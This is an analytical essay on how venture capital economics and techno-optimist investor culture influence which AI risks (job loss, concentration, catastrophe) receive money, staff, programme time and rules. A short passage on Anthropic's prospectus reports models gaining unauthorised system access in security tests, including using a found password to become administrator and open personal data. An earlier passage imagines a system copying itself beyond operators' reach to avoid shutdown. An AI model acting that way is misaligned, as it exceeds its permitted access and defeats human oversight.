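# How techno-optimist investor culture shapes which AI risks get taken seriously

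## Venture capital, techno-optimism and the AI risks in dispute

Venture capital, the money that professional investors put into young companies in exchange for part of the ownership, funded much of the artificial intelligence industry's growth. Venture capitalists also host conferences, publish essays that engineers and politicians read, and pay for lobbying and election campaigns. Many of them hold some form of techno-optimism, the view that technology, if left largely unrestricted, is the main source of human progress and the best solution to the problems it causes. Critics say this outlook determines which AI risks are taken seriously. Defenders answer that fears about new technology have often proved wrong and that delay also harms people.

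Investors disagree about AI risks, and some of them funded early work on the risk that AI could kill people on a vast scale. It is therefore unclear whether investor culture has drawn attention towards some risks and away from others. The answer depends partly on how investors make money.

### How a venture fund works

A venture capital fund pools other people's money to buy stakes in young companies. It is usually a partnership in which limited partners supply the capital. The general partners, who make up the venture firm, manage the fund and pick the companies, expecting most to fail and a few to earn back everything invested. *The anatomy of a modern fund structure*, a guide from Carta, which sells software to funds, lists university endowments, pension funds, insurers and wealthy families among the usual limited partners. They have no say in what the fund buys and cannot lose more than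 they put in. A schoolteacher's pension can therefore be partly invested in an AI start-up that neither the teacher nor the pension's trustees chose.

Choi, Metrick and Yasuda note that private equity partnerships, which include venture funds, usually last ten years and set the managers' pay in the initial contract. The customary terms, known as "2 and 20", are a yearly fee of 2% of the fund plus 20% of the profit, called carried interest. The managers risk little of their own money. The median venture manager's commitment is 1.7% of the fund, according to Carta's *New data*. In a $100 million fund, typical managers therefore put in $1.7 million, collect about $2 million a year while the full fee lasts, and keep $40 million if the fund makes a $200 million profit. They keep the fees even if the fund makes no profit.

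A fund's ten-year life also affects the companies it invests in. The NYU Entrepreneurial Institute (2025) tells student founders that most funds make their new investments in the first two to four years, then put more money into the winners. By year eight, the managers may want a quick exit (a sale or stock-market listing) and have little interest in a slow-growing company.

Venture capital returns follow a power law, with a very few investments producing most of a fund's profit. Three quarters of start-ups fail to return their investors' capital, according to the NYU Entrepreneurial Institute, and only one or two investments in a typical portfolio of ten bring very large returns. Fund managers therefore look for companies that could repay ten to a hundred times the original investment.

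Some of that pressure comes from the limited partners. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) writes that many of them want annual returns five to eight percentage points above a stock index. If the index returned 7% a year over a decade, they would expect at least 12 to 15%. At 12%, $100 million grows to about $311 million in ten years, compared with $197 million in the index. If a fund split $100 million equally among ten companies and eight returned nothing, the other two would have to return more than fifteen times what the fund invested in them to reach $311 million, and more once the managers take their share.

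a16z's *16 Definitions on the Economics of VC* (2016) likens venture capitalists to the agents of New Bedford, Massachusetts, who in the 1840s raised money from the rich to send out whaling ships. The top agents took an outsized share of the returns. About 30% of voyages lost money, which suggests that whaling had a lower failure rate than venture capital.

### Five investors and what they have said about AI

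Andreessen Horowitz is the most outspoken venture capital firm. Its co-founder Ben Horowitz announced in December 2023 that the firm would support political candidates who favour "an optimistic technology-enabled future" and oppose those who wanted to choke off important technologies (quoted in Karpf, 2023, *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism*).

Peter Thiel of Founders Fund was an early donor to research on the dangers of superhuman AI, but he now argues that fear of such dangers could become the pretext for a world government, which he thinks would be worse. Vinod Khosla, whose Khosla Ventures backed OpenAI in 2019, expects AI to become able to do most of the work in most jobs and has said that governments may have to redistribute the gains. David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia, raised a risk to investors' own money in 2024 when he asked where the industry would find the roughly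 $600 billion a year in revenue needed to justify its spending on chips and data centres.

Y Combinator funds start-ups at an early stage in return for a small stake. In 2015, its president, Sam Altman, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2024, under different leadership, Y Combinator campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill aimed at preventing catastrophic harm from the largest AI models.

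### From the Californian Ideology to techno-optimism

*The Californian Ideology*, a 1995 essay by Barbrook and Cameron, gave this outlook a hostile name before most of today's AI investors had a fund. It described a faith that united San Francisco's bohemians with its technology businesses. Heirs of the 1960s counterculture hoped that computer networks would create an "electronic agora", where anyone could speak without fear of censorship. Free-market conservatives expected an electronic marketplace, in which competition would break up monopolies and government would only get in the way. A well-paid programmer could believe in both. Technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change on a course of its own, united the two visions, as did a shared distrust of the state.

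Barbrook and Cameron's main objection was historical. Federal money supported the internet for its first twenty years, defence budgets subsidised successive generations of computers, and California's chip-makers joined a state-sponsored cartel as soon as Japanese companies threatened their market. Louis Rossetto, the publisher of *Wired* magazine, replied that the essay showed "a profound ignorance of economics". The history establishes that the state helped to build Silicon Valley, but it doesn't settle the two sides' underlying dispute over whether the state should steer what Silicon Valley builds next.

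"Californian Ideology" is still a critics' term. Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider (2023), in *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology*, call it a buzzword for criticising the technology industry. "Techno-optimist", by contrast, is a name that investors chose for themselves, above all in the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Marc Andreessen, the other founder of Andreessen Horowitz, published in October 2023. Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Karpf, a political communication scholar who is scornful of the manifesto, thinks it has been political since the 1990s because it makes demands on policy, namely that venture profits be taxed and portfolio companies be regulated as little as possible. Horowitz's announcement, two months after the manifesto, supports the claim that techno-optimism makes demands on policy. It is weaker evidence for the specific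 demands Karpf lists, since Horowitz also wrote that some regulation of AI is appropriate.

Someone can expect AI to cure diseases and still want a regulator to approve each product, as most people do with medicines. Techno-optimism adds the belief that entrepreneurs, engineers and investors should direct technology, with governments mostly out of the way. One serious argument for this is that if new technology is what lifted most people out of poverty and early death, then more people die with every year of delay, and nobody counts them because nobody can identify who would have been saved. Another is that officials who must approve inventions in advance know less than the thousands of people trying things out. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022, goes furthest. Its supporters want AI development to be sped up and free of central control.

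Some critics group free-market technologists with longtermists, who give great moral weight to people in the far future. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) treats both as part of a single programme driven by venture capital speculation. Both groups believe AI will transform civilisation, and they have sometimes had the same backers. But grouping them together obscures a disagreement about AI risk. Longtermist ideas are influential in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has funded much work on catastrophic AI risk. Accelerationists think that work slows progress.

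### Three risks

Public debate often divides people who worry about AI into two camps. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers, who also wanted better control of AI, objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected harms the industry was already causing.

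Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, accept that the dispute is real but reject dividing it into two camps. One root difference, they write, is how likely people think AI is to escape human control. But the supposed camps overlap, disagree internally and support many of the same policies. Questions such as whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic don't divide people by camp. Sorting views by the harm people fear is clearer than sorting them by camp, and three harms recur in the arguments about investors.

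**Job loss** means that AI eliminates people's jobs or lowers their pay faster than they can find comparable work. A company that uses an AI system to answer customer calls has automated a task. The harm comes if the people who used to answer those calls are still out of work a year later or earning much less.

**Concentration** occurs when AI causes money, computing power, markets or political power to gather in a few hands. For example, if a country's hospitals, banks and ministries all depended on one company's model, that company could raise its price or withdraw service from a government it disliked.

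**Catastrophic risk** is the chance that AI causes mass death, loss of human control or comparable harm, through misuse or its own behaviour. It would be misuse if a small group used an AI system to design and release a virus that killed millions. An example of losing control would be a system that copied itself beyond its operators' reach and kept them from shutting it down.

People can worry about one of these risks without worrying about the others. Talk of risk can also be good for business. A warning that a product might end the world implies that the product is powerful, and Bristow and colleagues count the commercial value of that story among the complications in the debate. Belsunces Gonçalves goes further, arguing that investors who back projects to protect humanity's future get to present themselves as its guardians. If that is right, investor culture could draw attention towards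 catastrophe and away from job loss.

### How a problem reaches the agenda

Agenda-setting is influence over which problems people discuss and act on, as distinct from what they decide about them. The idea comes partly from a dispute over who ran American towns. Bachrach and Baratz (1962) began *Two Faces of Power* from the observation that sociologists kept finding power held by a few people, while political scientists kept finding it widely spread. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) complained that many investigators looked for power only where somebody was making a decision. They used "nondecision-making" to mean confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and procedures. For example, a council may vote freely on parks and parking for years while nobody proposes a motion about the smoke from the town's largest employer, and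 the voting record would not reveal the omission.

The obvious weakness is that a motion nobody proposed is hard to observe. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) pressed this objection, arguing that Bachrach and Baratz's approach did not help empirical analysis and led researchers to pursue the minutiae of politics.

*From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) sets out the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 account of how problems reach the political agenda. Three streams run through a political system more or less independently: problems that people want solved, proposals that experts have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, lobbying and public mood. A problem gets onto the agenda when the streams meet, usually for a short time. For job loss, that might be a wave of layoffs, a worked-out scheme for wage insurance and a newly elected majority, all in the same year. A crisis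 alone may not be enough, because much depends on whether organised groups are ready to use it. Some people, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, make a career of being ready to use such openings.

Investors could in principle work on every stream by publicising one problem over another, paying for proposals and spending on elections. Signé reports that Khanal and colleagues have made this case for the largest technology companies, which they call "super policy entrepreneurs". Venture firms are smaller and mostly do not run the platforms on which people argue, so applying the same claim to them requires separate evidence. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) explains how a small group can also keep control of an issue by presenting it as already solved, or as too dull or technical for outsiders. Officials seldom need much persuading to accept this, because they must ignore ninety-nine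 issues for each one they attend to.

Being talked about is a weak form of success. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of US federal AI policy, found that advocates of AI ethics had done remarkably well at getting social and ethical questions into the discussion. Policy itself still followed the older pattern of economic and geopolitical goals, with the ethics layered in. A risk is taken seriously, in the sense that matters for judging investors' influence, when it receives at least one of four things that an outsider can observe:

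- **Money:** grants, budgets and investments meant for work on that risk.
- **Staff:** people whose job it is to study or reduce it.
- **Programme time:** sessions at conferences and hearings on the risk itself, beyond a passing remark in a talk about something else.
- **Binding rules:** laws, regulations or contracts with a penalty for breaking them. A voluntary pledge does not count.

These measure attention, not merit. A risk may get little of any of them because it is small.

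### The claim and its simplest rival

The causal claim is that techno-optimist investors, through their funding, events, essays and politics, have changed how much money, staff, programme time and rule-making each AI risk receives. They could have increased attention to some risks and reduced it for others. The simplest alternative explanation is that investors repeat views formed elsewhere, among engineers, economists, voters or defence officials, and that each risk would have received much the same attention without the investors' influence.

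An example from Bachrach and Baratz shows how hard it is to tell whether power changed what someone did. An armed sentry orders a man in uniform to halt, and he halts. If the man is a trained soldier who obeys sentries as a matter of course, the gun made no difference and the sentry exercised no power. Similarly, a senator who takes an investor's donation and then votes against an AI law may have opposed the law all along. Bachrach and Baratz also describe a second problem, the "rule of anticipated reactions." A president who sends Congress only the bills it already likes will win every vote without having any power over it. A lobby that asks only for what legislators were ready to give would also succeed every time without having any power over them.

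The same difficulty arises inside the industry. Karpf calls Andreessen's manifesto a shibboleth, or password, because founders can learn from it which positions to adopt if they want access to the firm's resources. If founders change their views or stop voicing some of them as a result, investors are influencing them. But founders would also sound like their backers if investors picked people who already agreed with them. Distinguishing the two requires evidence about timing, such as what founders said before they received funding, and a comparison with people who never needed it.

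The public may also influence which AI risks get attention. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff distinguishes economic, geopolitical and ethical framings of AI for US policymakers. According to Signé, Schiff found that public attention on social media influenced policymakers' attention to AI only when the discussion was about economics, and had no such effect when it was about ethics. Job loss is the most economic of the three risks. To attribute the attention it gets to investors, one would have to show that they had an effect beyond what public worry would have produced anyway.

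## What venture funds reward and where their money goes

Even if investors get their opinions about AI from engineers or voters, a venture fund's terms give its managers reasons to weigh some risks more heavily than others. Harm to outsiders affects a fund's returns only if it also makes one of the fund's companies less valuable, so large harms can leave returns unchanged.

### A safeguard the fund would refuse

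Suppose a fund pays $10 million for 10% of a young AI firm. The firm has a 5% chance of becoming worth $10 billion and otherwise becomes worthless. But in a fifth of the successes, the product does $60 billion of harm to people outside the firm, and the firm goes bankrupt. That leaves a 4% chance that the fund's stake is worth $1 billion, a 1% chance of disaster and a 95% chance of ordinary failure. The fund's expected payoff is 4% of $1 billion, or $40 million, four times what it paid.

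The example's 4% chance of a hundredfold return is generous. Fewer than 5% of venture investments return at least twenty times the money put in, according to Kyle Stanford's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025), a note for the data company PitchBook.

The shareholders together can expect to gain $400 million. Everyone else can expect $600 million in harm (1% of $60 billion). On those two figures alone, the world would be better off if nobody had started the firm.

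Now suppose the engineers propose a safeguard, such as six more months of testing. It removes the danger but gives rivals time to catch up, so the chance of success falls to 3.5%.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the firm ends up worth $10 billion | 4% | 3.5% |
| Chance of disaster | 1% | 0 |
| Expected value of the firm | $400 million | $350 million |
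| Expected value of the fund's 10% | $40 million | $35 million |
| Expected harm to others | $600 million | 0 |

The safeguard would cost the fund $5 million and spare other people $600 million in harm, so a fund that considers only its own return would not pay for it. It would still decline if the harm were $600 billion, because bankruptcy already costs the fund everything it can lose.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed the general case in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A "judgment proof" party is one without enough assets to pay for the harm it does. In Shavell's model, such a party treats any loss larger than its assets as if it were only as large as its assets. It therefore takes too little care, does too much of the risky activity, and has less reason to buy insurance.

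Shareholders are even better protected, since they normally lose only what they paid for their shares. Suppose instead that the firm's $10 billion went to the victims and the owners had to pay the other $50 billion. The fund's share would be $5 billion, and a 1% chance of owing that much is an expected loss of $50 million. The fund's expected payoff would drop from $40 million to minus $10 million, so it would insist on the safeguard.

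The law can narrow the gap without going that far. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell showed that this can induce proper care even in some firms that could not pay for the whole harm, because taking care frees them from liability. Compulsory insurance is another common proposal, but it requires insurers that can cover the losses. Anthropic, one of the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models), told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

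### What the example leaves out

The example leaves out the benefit to customers, and including it can reverse the conclusion. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States captured about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers. If that held for this firm, a success worth $10 billion to shareholders would be worth about $455 billion to society. If the chance of a harmless success fell by half a percentage point, society would lose about $2.3 billion in expected benefits to avoid $600 million in expected harm, so the fund would be right to refuse. The loss and the avoided harm would be equal if a success were worth $120 billion to society, twelve times the value of the firm.

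This is the techno-optimist argument about the cost of delay, put into numbers. It assumes that nobody else would offer the product if the firm failed. If a rival would launch the same product a year later, and the benefits would last twenty years, society would lose about a twentieth of that $2.3 billion, or $115 million, and the safeguard would again be worth having. Several companies sell similar AI models, so for many products it seems more realistic to assume that a rival would step in. That assumption is less convincing for a drug that only one firm is developing.

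A disaster could also damage the fund's reputation and its other companies. Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier lab could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses" on the whole industry (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). In the example, refusing the safeguard gains the fund $5 million, so a disaster with a 1% chance of happening would cancel the gain if it cost the fund's other holdings $500 million. A small fund does not have that much to lose, but Andreessen Horowitz raised $14.2 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. By this reasoning, the largest AI investors should want safeguards more than small ones do.

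A disaster such as an engineered virus would also harm investors and the retired teachers whose pensions they manage. But each of them would bear only a tiny part of the total harm, and restraining one company would do little to reduce their own risk if its competitors carried on.

The same incentives lead investors to weigh the three risks differently. Catastrophe counts against an investment only up to the value of everything the fund owns. Job loss can be a source of revenue, because some customers buy AI to employ fewer people, and the workers bear the cost. Investors often hope for concentration, at least in the form of one company dominating a market. *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026), a quarterly report from PitchBook and the US venture industry's trade association, attributes the highest AI valuations to expectations of fast revenue growth and "market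 capture". Risks that threaten the company itself, such as a shortage of chips or the loss of a large customer, count in full.

### What investors check

Studies of due diligence, the checks investors make before they buy a stake, provide evidence of what investors do that incentives alone can't. In *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, Gompers, Gornall, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. About 95% named the management team as an important factor in choosing investments, and 47% named it as the most important. The business model, product and market came next. For each deal they completed, firms spent an average of 118 hours on due diligence and called an average of ten references.

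The survey shows what investors in general put first, but it cannot show that they ignored harm to outsiders, because the researchers did not include such harm among the main factors they compared. A careful investor might have considered it when judging the product or the founders' honesty. The survey also predates the boom in generative AI.

For *Risky Business* (2021), Amnesty International reviewed fifty of the largest venture firms and three start-up accelerators, which give young companies money and training. Only one had human-rights checks that might meet the United Nations standard for businesses. In 2023, Amnesty's US branch and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit, looked at ten venture firms and two accelerators that were investing heavily in generative AI. Three of the twelve had publicly committed to considering responsible technology when investing, and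 only one said it checked for human-rights problems before putting money into a company.

Amnesty is a campaigning organisation, twelve firms is a small sample, and a firm may make checks that it does not publish. Amnesty's reviews also concern human rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, which overlap only partly with the three risks here. Still, most of these firms had not published a policy, although doing so costs almost nothing.

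In November 2023 about 35 venture firms, including General Catalyst, publicly signed voluntary guidelines from the non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs. The guidelines call for start-ups to test their AI products and forecast the risks. Firms that signed face no penalty for ignoring them.

Fund managers must also please their own investors. In a discussion printed in the *Venture Monitor*, Rick Zullo of the venture firm Equal Ventures described limited partners as asking "who is going to win in the future". That is one manager's impression, but a rule the US Department of Labor proposed in March 2026 has a similar focus. It would protect the people who choose investments for workplace retirement plans if they weigh six factors, which the accountant Nicholas Tsafos lists in the same report as performance, fees, liquidity, valuation, benchmarks and complexity. They could weigh all six without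 considering harm to outsiders, unless that harm threatened returns.

Recent questions about Anthropic were similar. *Anthropic*, a PitchBook analyst note from June 2026 (Rolfes, 2026), set out what the company's prospectus would have to show to justify a $965 billion valuation. Interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes wanted to know how much computing capacity the company had secured for 2027 and 2028, and what would happen to its finances if new sites opened late. The interviewer also asked about the danger of AI models "going rogue", but as a risk to investors and the value of their shares.

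### The risks in Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the American public has to list what could go wrong. Anthropic published its prospectus, which describes the business to potential investors, on October 26, 2026. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, the rocket and AI company that listed its shares in June. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus.

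The length means less than it seems to. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, though its business has much less to do with catastrophe. Companies also have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, since shareholders may sue over a risk they left out.

The contents are more unusual. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse AI systems or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan reports that it also says AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries". Ortutay and Mills do not mention job loss in their accounts of the filing, though that may only reflect what surprised them most.

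Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills writes, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

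A prospectus is written for shareholders, so it treats harm to the public mainly as a cause of harm to the business. Ortutay quotes Anthropic's warning that AI may develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which would make safety incidents, new regulation and damage to the company's reputation more likely. The prospectus treats hostility to AI similarly. Before the filing, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* cited a CNBC report that the company would present public hostility to its products and data centres as a key risk factor.

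Anthropic also acknowledges the conflict in the worked example. It tells investors that its success depends largely on building the best models, and that those models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. It has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, and some of the agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, so six extra months of testing would be expensive.

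The prospectus is good evidence that a frontier lab considers catastrophe serious enough to warn buyers about. We can infer little from it about the buyers' own views, because they may read the warning and still decide that the expected return is worth the risk.

### How much money went into AI

AI companies have received most of the venture money invested in the United States since the start of 2025. According to Stanford and colleagues, they received 65.5% of the value of US venture deals in 2025 and 86% in the first half of 2026. Deals in those six months totaled $412.7 billion, more than in any full year on record. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that the US total for 2026 had reached $515.8 billion by the end of September, with AI's share at 82.7%. These figures imply that AI companies received a little under 70% in the third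 quarter, still above their share in 2025.

Estimates of worldwide venture investment vary by source. Crunchbase counted $440 billion in 2025 and $510 billion in the first half of 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*), while PitchBook counted $512 billion in 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *PitchBook*). For the third quarter of 2026, Crunchbase counted $159 billion, 64% of which went to AI start-ups (International Business Times, 2026, *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding*), and the accounting firm KPMG counted $170.9 billion (Financial News, 2026, *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter*).

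| Period | Area | Total | AI's share | Whose data | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | US | $319.2 billion | 65.5% | PitchBook | Stanford and colleagues |
| 2025 | World | $512 billion | More than half | PitchBook | SiliconANGLE |
| 2025 | World | $440 billion | Not given | Crunchbase | Riley |
| January–June 2026 | US | $412.7 billion | 86% | PitchBook | Stanford and colleagues |
| January–June 2026 | World | $510 billion | More than 70% in the second quarter | Crunchbase | Riley |
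| July–September 2026 | World | $159 billion | 64% | Crunchbase | International Business Times |
| July–September 2026 | World | $170.9 billion | Not given | KPMG | Financial News |

The largest differences in the table arise because the figures cover different areas. When two sources cover the same area and period, their totals differ because they compile their figures differently. KPMG uses PitchBook's data, so its totals tend to be closer to PitchBook's than to Crunchbase's.

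PitchBook counts shares bought by almost any outside investor, from wealthy individuals to corporations. It leaves out pure loans but includes deals that are partly debt. Compilers can disagree most about large rounds because investors often pay in instalments. Anthropic raised $65 billion in the second quarter of 2026, for example, but investors had already committed $15 billion of it. Compilers also revise their figures as late reports arrive. PitchBook's total for the US in 2025 fell from $321.6 billion in its spring report to $319.2 billion in its summer one.

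AI's share also depends on which companies count as AI companies. PitchBook gives one company several labels, and its AI label covers Stripe, which processes payments, and Polymarket, where people bet on future events. The *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) valued venture-backed AI companies at $3.3 trillion at the end of 2025 and venture-backed subscription software companies at $3.6 trillion, but many companies belong to both groups. An AI share of 86% therefore does not mean that 86% of the money went to developing AI models.

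### A few companies and a few firms

Much of the money went to very few companies. The ten largest US deals took 38.9% of the total in the first nine months of 2025, up from 18.8% in 2015, according to Stanford. The five largest took 73.2% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the spring *Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026). OpenAI alone raised $122 billion. KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026) reports that five American companies raised $188.6 billion that quarter, more than half of the world total. In the first six months of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic raised 43% of all the venture money that Crunchbase counted worldwide.

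The money then spread out somewhat. In the third quarter, a record 27 companies raised at least $1 billion each, but together they raised only about a third of the world total.

The growth of the largest deals does not appear to have reduced funding for the rest. US deals of less than $100 million came to about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026, a steady pace of roughly $100 billion a year. Their share of the total fell from 43.8% to 33.1% to 12.5% over the same periods because the largest deals grew so much. Stanford similarly judged that the four biggest deals of 2025 had probably not diverted money from others.

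Concentration among the venture firms themselves is easier to connect to opinions about AI. In the first quarter of 2026, five firms raised 73.1% of the money that limited partners newly committed to US venture funds. Over the first half of the year, Andreessen Horowitz raised $14.2 billion, Founders Fund $10.6 billion and Thrive Capital $10 billion, together 48.1% of the total. First-time funds raised $3.4 billion. About a third of the new money went to Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen wrote the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and Founders Fund, which Peter Thiel co-founded.

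Stanford worries that as fewer firms raise money, "ideas consolidate around fewer decision-makers". The worry is about investment returns, but it applies equally to ideas about risk. Stanford and colleagues explain that limited partners had received little cash back from earlier investments and were favouring managers with long records, so the concentration isn't evidence that they chose these firms for their politics. Concentrated funding may also give investors and AI companies more power over everyone else, which is a separate question.

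### Money that did not come from venture funds

Venture firms supplied only part of the money in these deals, although data companies call them all "venture capital". According to Stanford, large technology corporations supplied much of the money in the biggest deals of 2025. SoftBank, a Japanese technology conglomerate, led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Meta paid more than $14 billion for nearly half of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. Anthropic's $13 billion round that September included the sovereign wealth funds of Qatar and Singapore alongside venture firms such as Lightspeed.

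The pattern continued in the first half of 2026, when corporations took part in US deals worth $330.1 billion, although they joined only about a fifth of all deals. Asset managers, hedge funds, mutual funds and sovereign funds took part in deals worth $325.1 billion. These sums overlap because many deals included both groups. They also count a deal's full value even if an investor supplied only a small part of it, so they don't measure how much each group invested.

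US venture funds raised $74.9 billion in 2025 and $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026. If they had spent all of it on US companies in those six months, they would have covered 36% of the $412.7 billion in deals. The comparison is rough because funds spread new investments over several years and had unspent money from earlier years, and foreign funds also invest in American companies. Even so, it suggests that much of the money in the largest rounds came from outside venture funds.

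This limits what investor culture can explain. A cloud company that buys shares in an AI lab may want a customer for its data centres, and a chip-maker may want a buyer for its chips. Either could invest for these reasons without holding techno-optimist beliefs. Some venture firms have moved towards the same kind of business. Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan writes in the *Venture Monitor* that funds with large positions in a few frontier labs increasingly resemble investors in private infrastructure.

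Venture firms have more say than sovereign funds over which companies get started. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator each made 46 investments in very young companies in the first quarter of 2026, according to the spring report by Stanford and colleagues. A founder looking for a first few million dollars is much more likely to deal with one of these firms than with a sovereign fund. If investors' attitudes to risk change what founders do, this early stage is a likely point for it to happen.

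### Spending on safety

AI safety research tries to make AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. Much of this work happens inside companies, so its total cost is hard to work out, and outsiders tend to count people or grants. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked in the field full-time, about 600 of them in technical roles and the rest in policy and other non-technical roles. Assuming each person costs $300,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, the total would be about $330 million a year. The head count depends on which company employees are included.

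The grants on offer were roughly similar in size or smaller. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a large funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, invited applications for $40 million in grants for technical safety research. That July, the British government's AI Security Institute and its partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as intended.

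US venture investors and their partners put $209 billion into AI companies in 2025. That is about $630 for every dollar spent on safety research, using the estimate of $330 million for safety spending. If each safety worker cost $1 million, the ratio would still be about 190 to one.

Some investors do fund businesses that work on AI safety. Goodfire, which makes tools for examining how AI models work internally, raised $50 million in 2025 and $150 million in early 2026. Irregular, which tests the security of models for AI companies, raised $80 million in 2025 from Sequoia and others. Both have customers who will pay to understand or protect their models. A start-up that tried to reduce the concentration of political power, or to support people who have lost their jobs, would probably find it harder to attract paying customers.

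The size of this sector depends on what counts as safety. Safe Superintelligence, a company that says it wants to build superhuman AI safely, raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times. That is about eighteen times as much as Goodfire and Irregular raised in the three rounds above. Anthropic's founders write that they set up the company in large part to "help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". Counting all of Anthropic's funding as safety investment would place safety among the best-funded causes in the history of venture capital, but counting none of it would leave out Anthropic's spending on safety researchers.

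A ratio of 630 to one is weak evidence of how much anyone values safety. Training a frontier model takes data centres full of expensive chips, while much safety research needs mainly skilled people and access to models, so even a well-funded safety field could cost far less than the industry it studies. The two sums also overlap, because labs pay for their own safety teams out of the money they raise. Investors expect their money back, whereas most donors do not, so a grant and an investment of the same size do not reflect the same degree of concern.

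US investment in AI companies grew by 80% between 2024 and 2025, from $115.8 billion to $209 billion. Unless safety research grew at a similar pace, each safety researcher had more models and products to examine. That would be concerning even if nobody had decided to neglect safety.

An investor's priorities would show more clearly in a choice between a safeguard and a slightly better chance of success, as in the worked example. But company boards make those choices in private, and outsiders rarely learn that anyone proposed the safeguard.

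## Investor conferences and futurist events

Boardroom decisions are mostly private, but investors also discuss AI at conferences, where organisers publish speaker lists and reporters take notes. So conferences are a good place to look for programme time, one of the four signs that people take a risk seriously.

### How an event can set an agenda

The host of an event chooses the speakers and sometimes interviews them. Upfront Ventures' *2026 Upfront Summit Live Blog* (2026) describes the venture firm's annual gathering of 1,000 investors, founders and others in Los Angeles. The agenda in the firm's *Upfront Summit* lists partner Mark Suster interviewing Harley Finkelstein of Shopify about how AI agents are transforming commerce.

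Sponsors may also influence the programme, though this is harder to show. The cryptocurrency company Abra helped sponsor the 2025 Abundance Summit, according to Abundance360's *Abundance Summit*, and Abra's chief executive spoke in two sessions on cryptocurrency in 2026. Abra may have paid for a place on stage, or the organisers may have liked the speaker.

An audience also learns what its other members think. The political scientist Michael Chwe argues in a guest article posted by Farrell (2015), *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*, that people often hold back from joint action, such as a protest march, because they can't tell whether others will join in. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

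Suppose 60 of 100 investors at a dinner privately worry that AI will put many people out of work, but each would say so only if they thought at least 30 others agreed. If each guesses that only ten others do, nobody speaks, and the silence seems to confirm the guess. An anonymous poll with the results shown on a screen would reveal the 60, and everyone would know that the others had seen it too. Loud applause for a speaker who mocked the worry would make it seem even less common.

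Chwe cites an experiment by Eric Arias in a rural community in Oaxaca, Mexico, with an audio soap opera against violence towards women. The soap opera affected people's attitudes when they heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings, but had no significant effect when they heard it at home on a CD player. Hearing a message together may have a weaker effect on conference guests, because they don't have to live with one another afterwards.

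Events also help people make business contacts. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, the year they co-founded the AI lab DeepMind. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021) describes how they used the trip to meet Peter Thiel, who became an early investor. A conference known for warnings about superhuman AI thus helped a company that was trying to build it find funding.

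### From the Singularity Summits to the Abundance Summit

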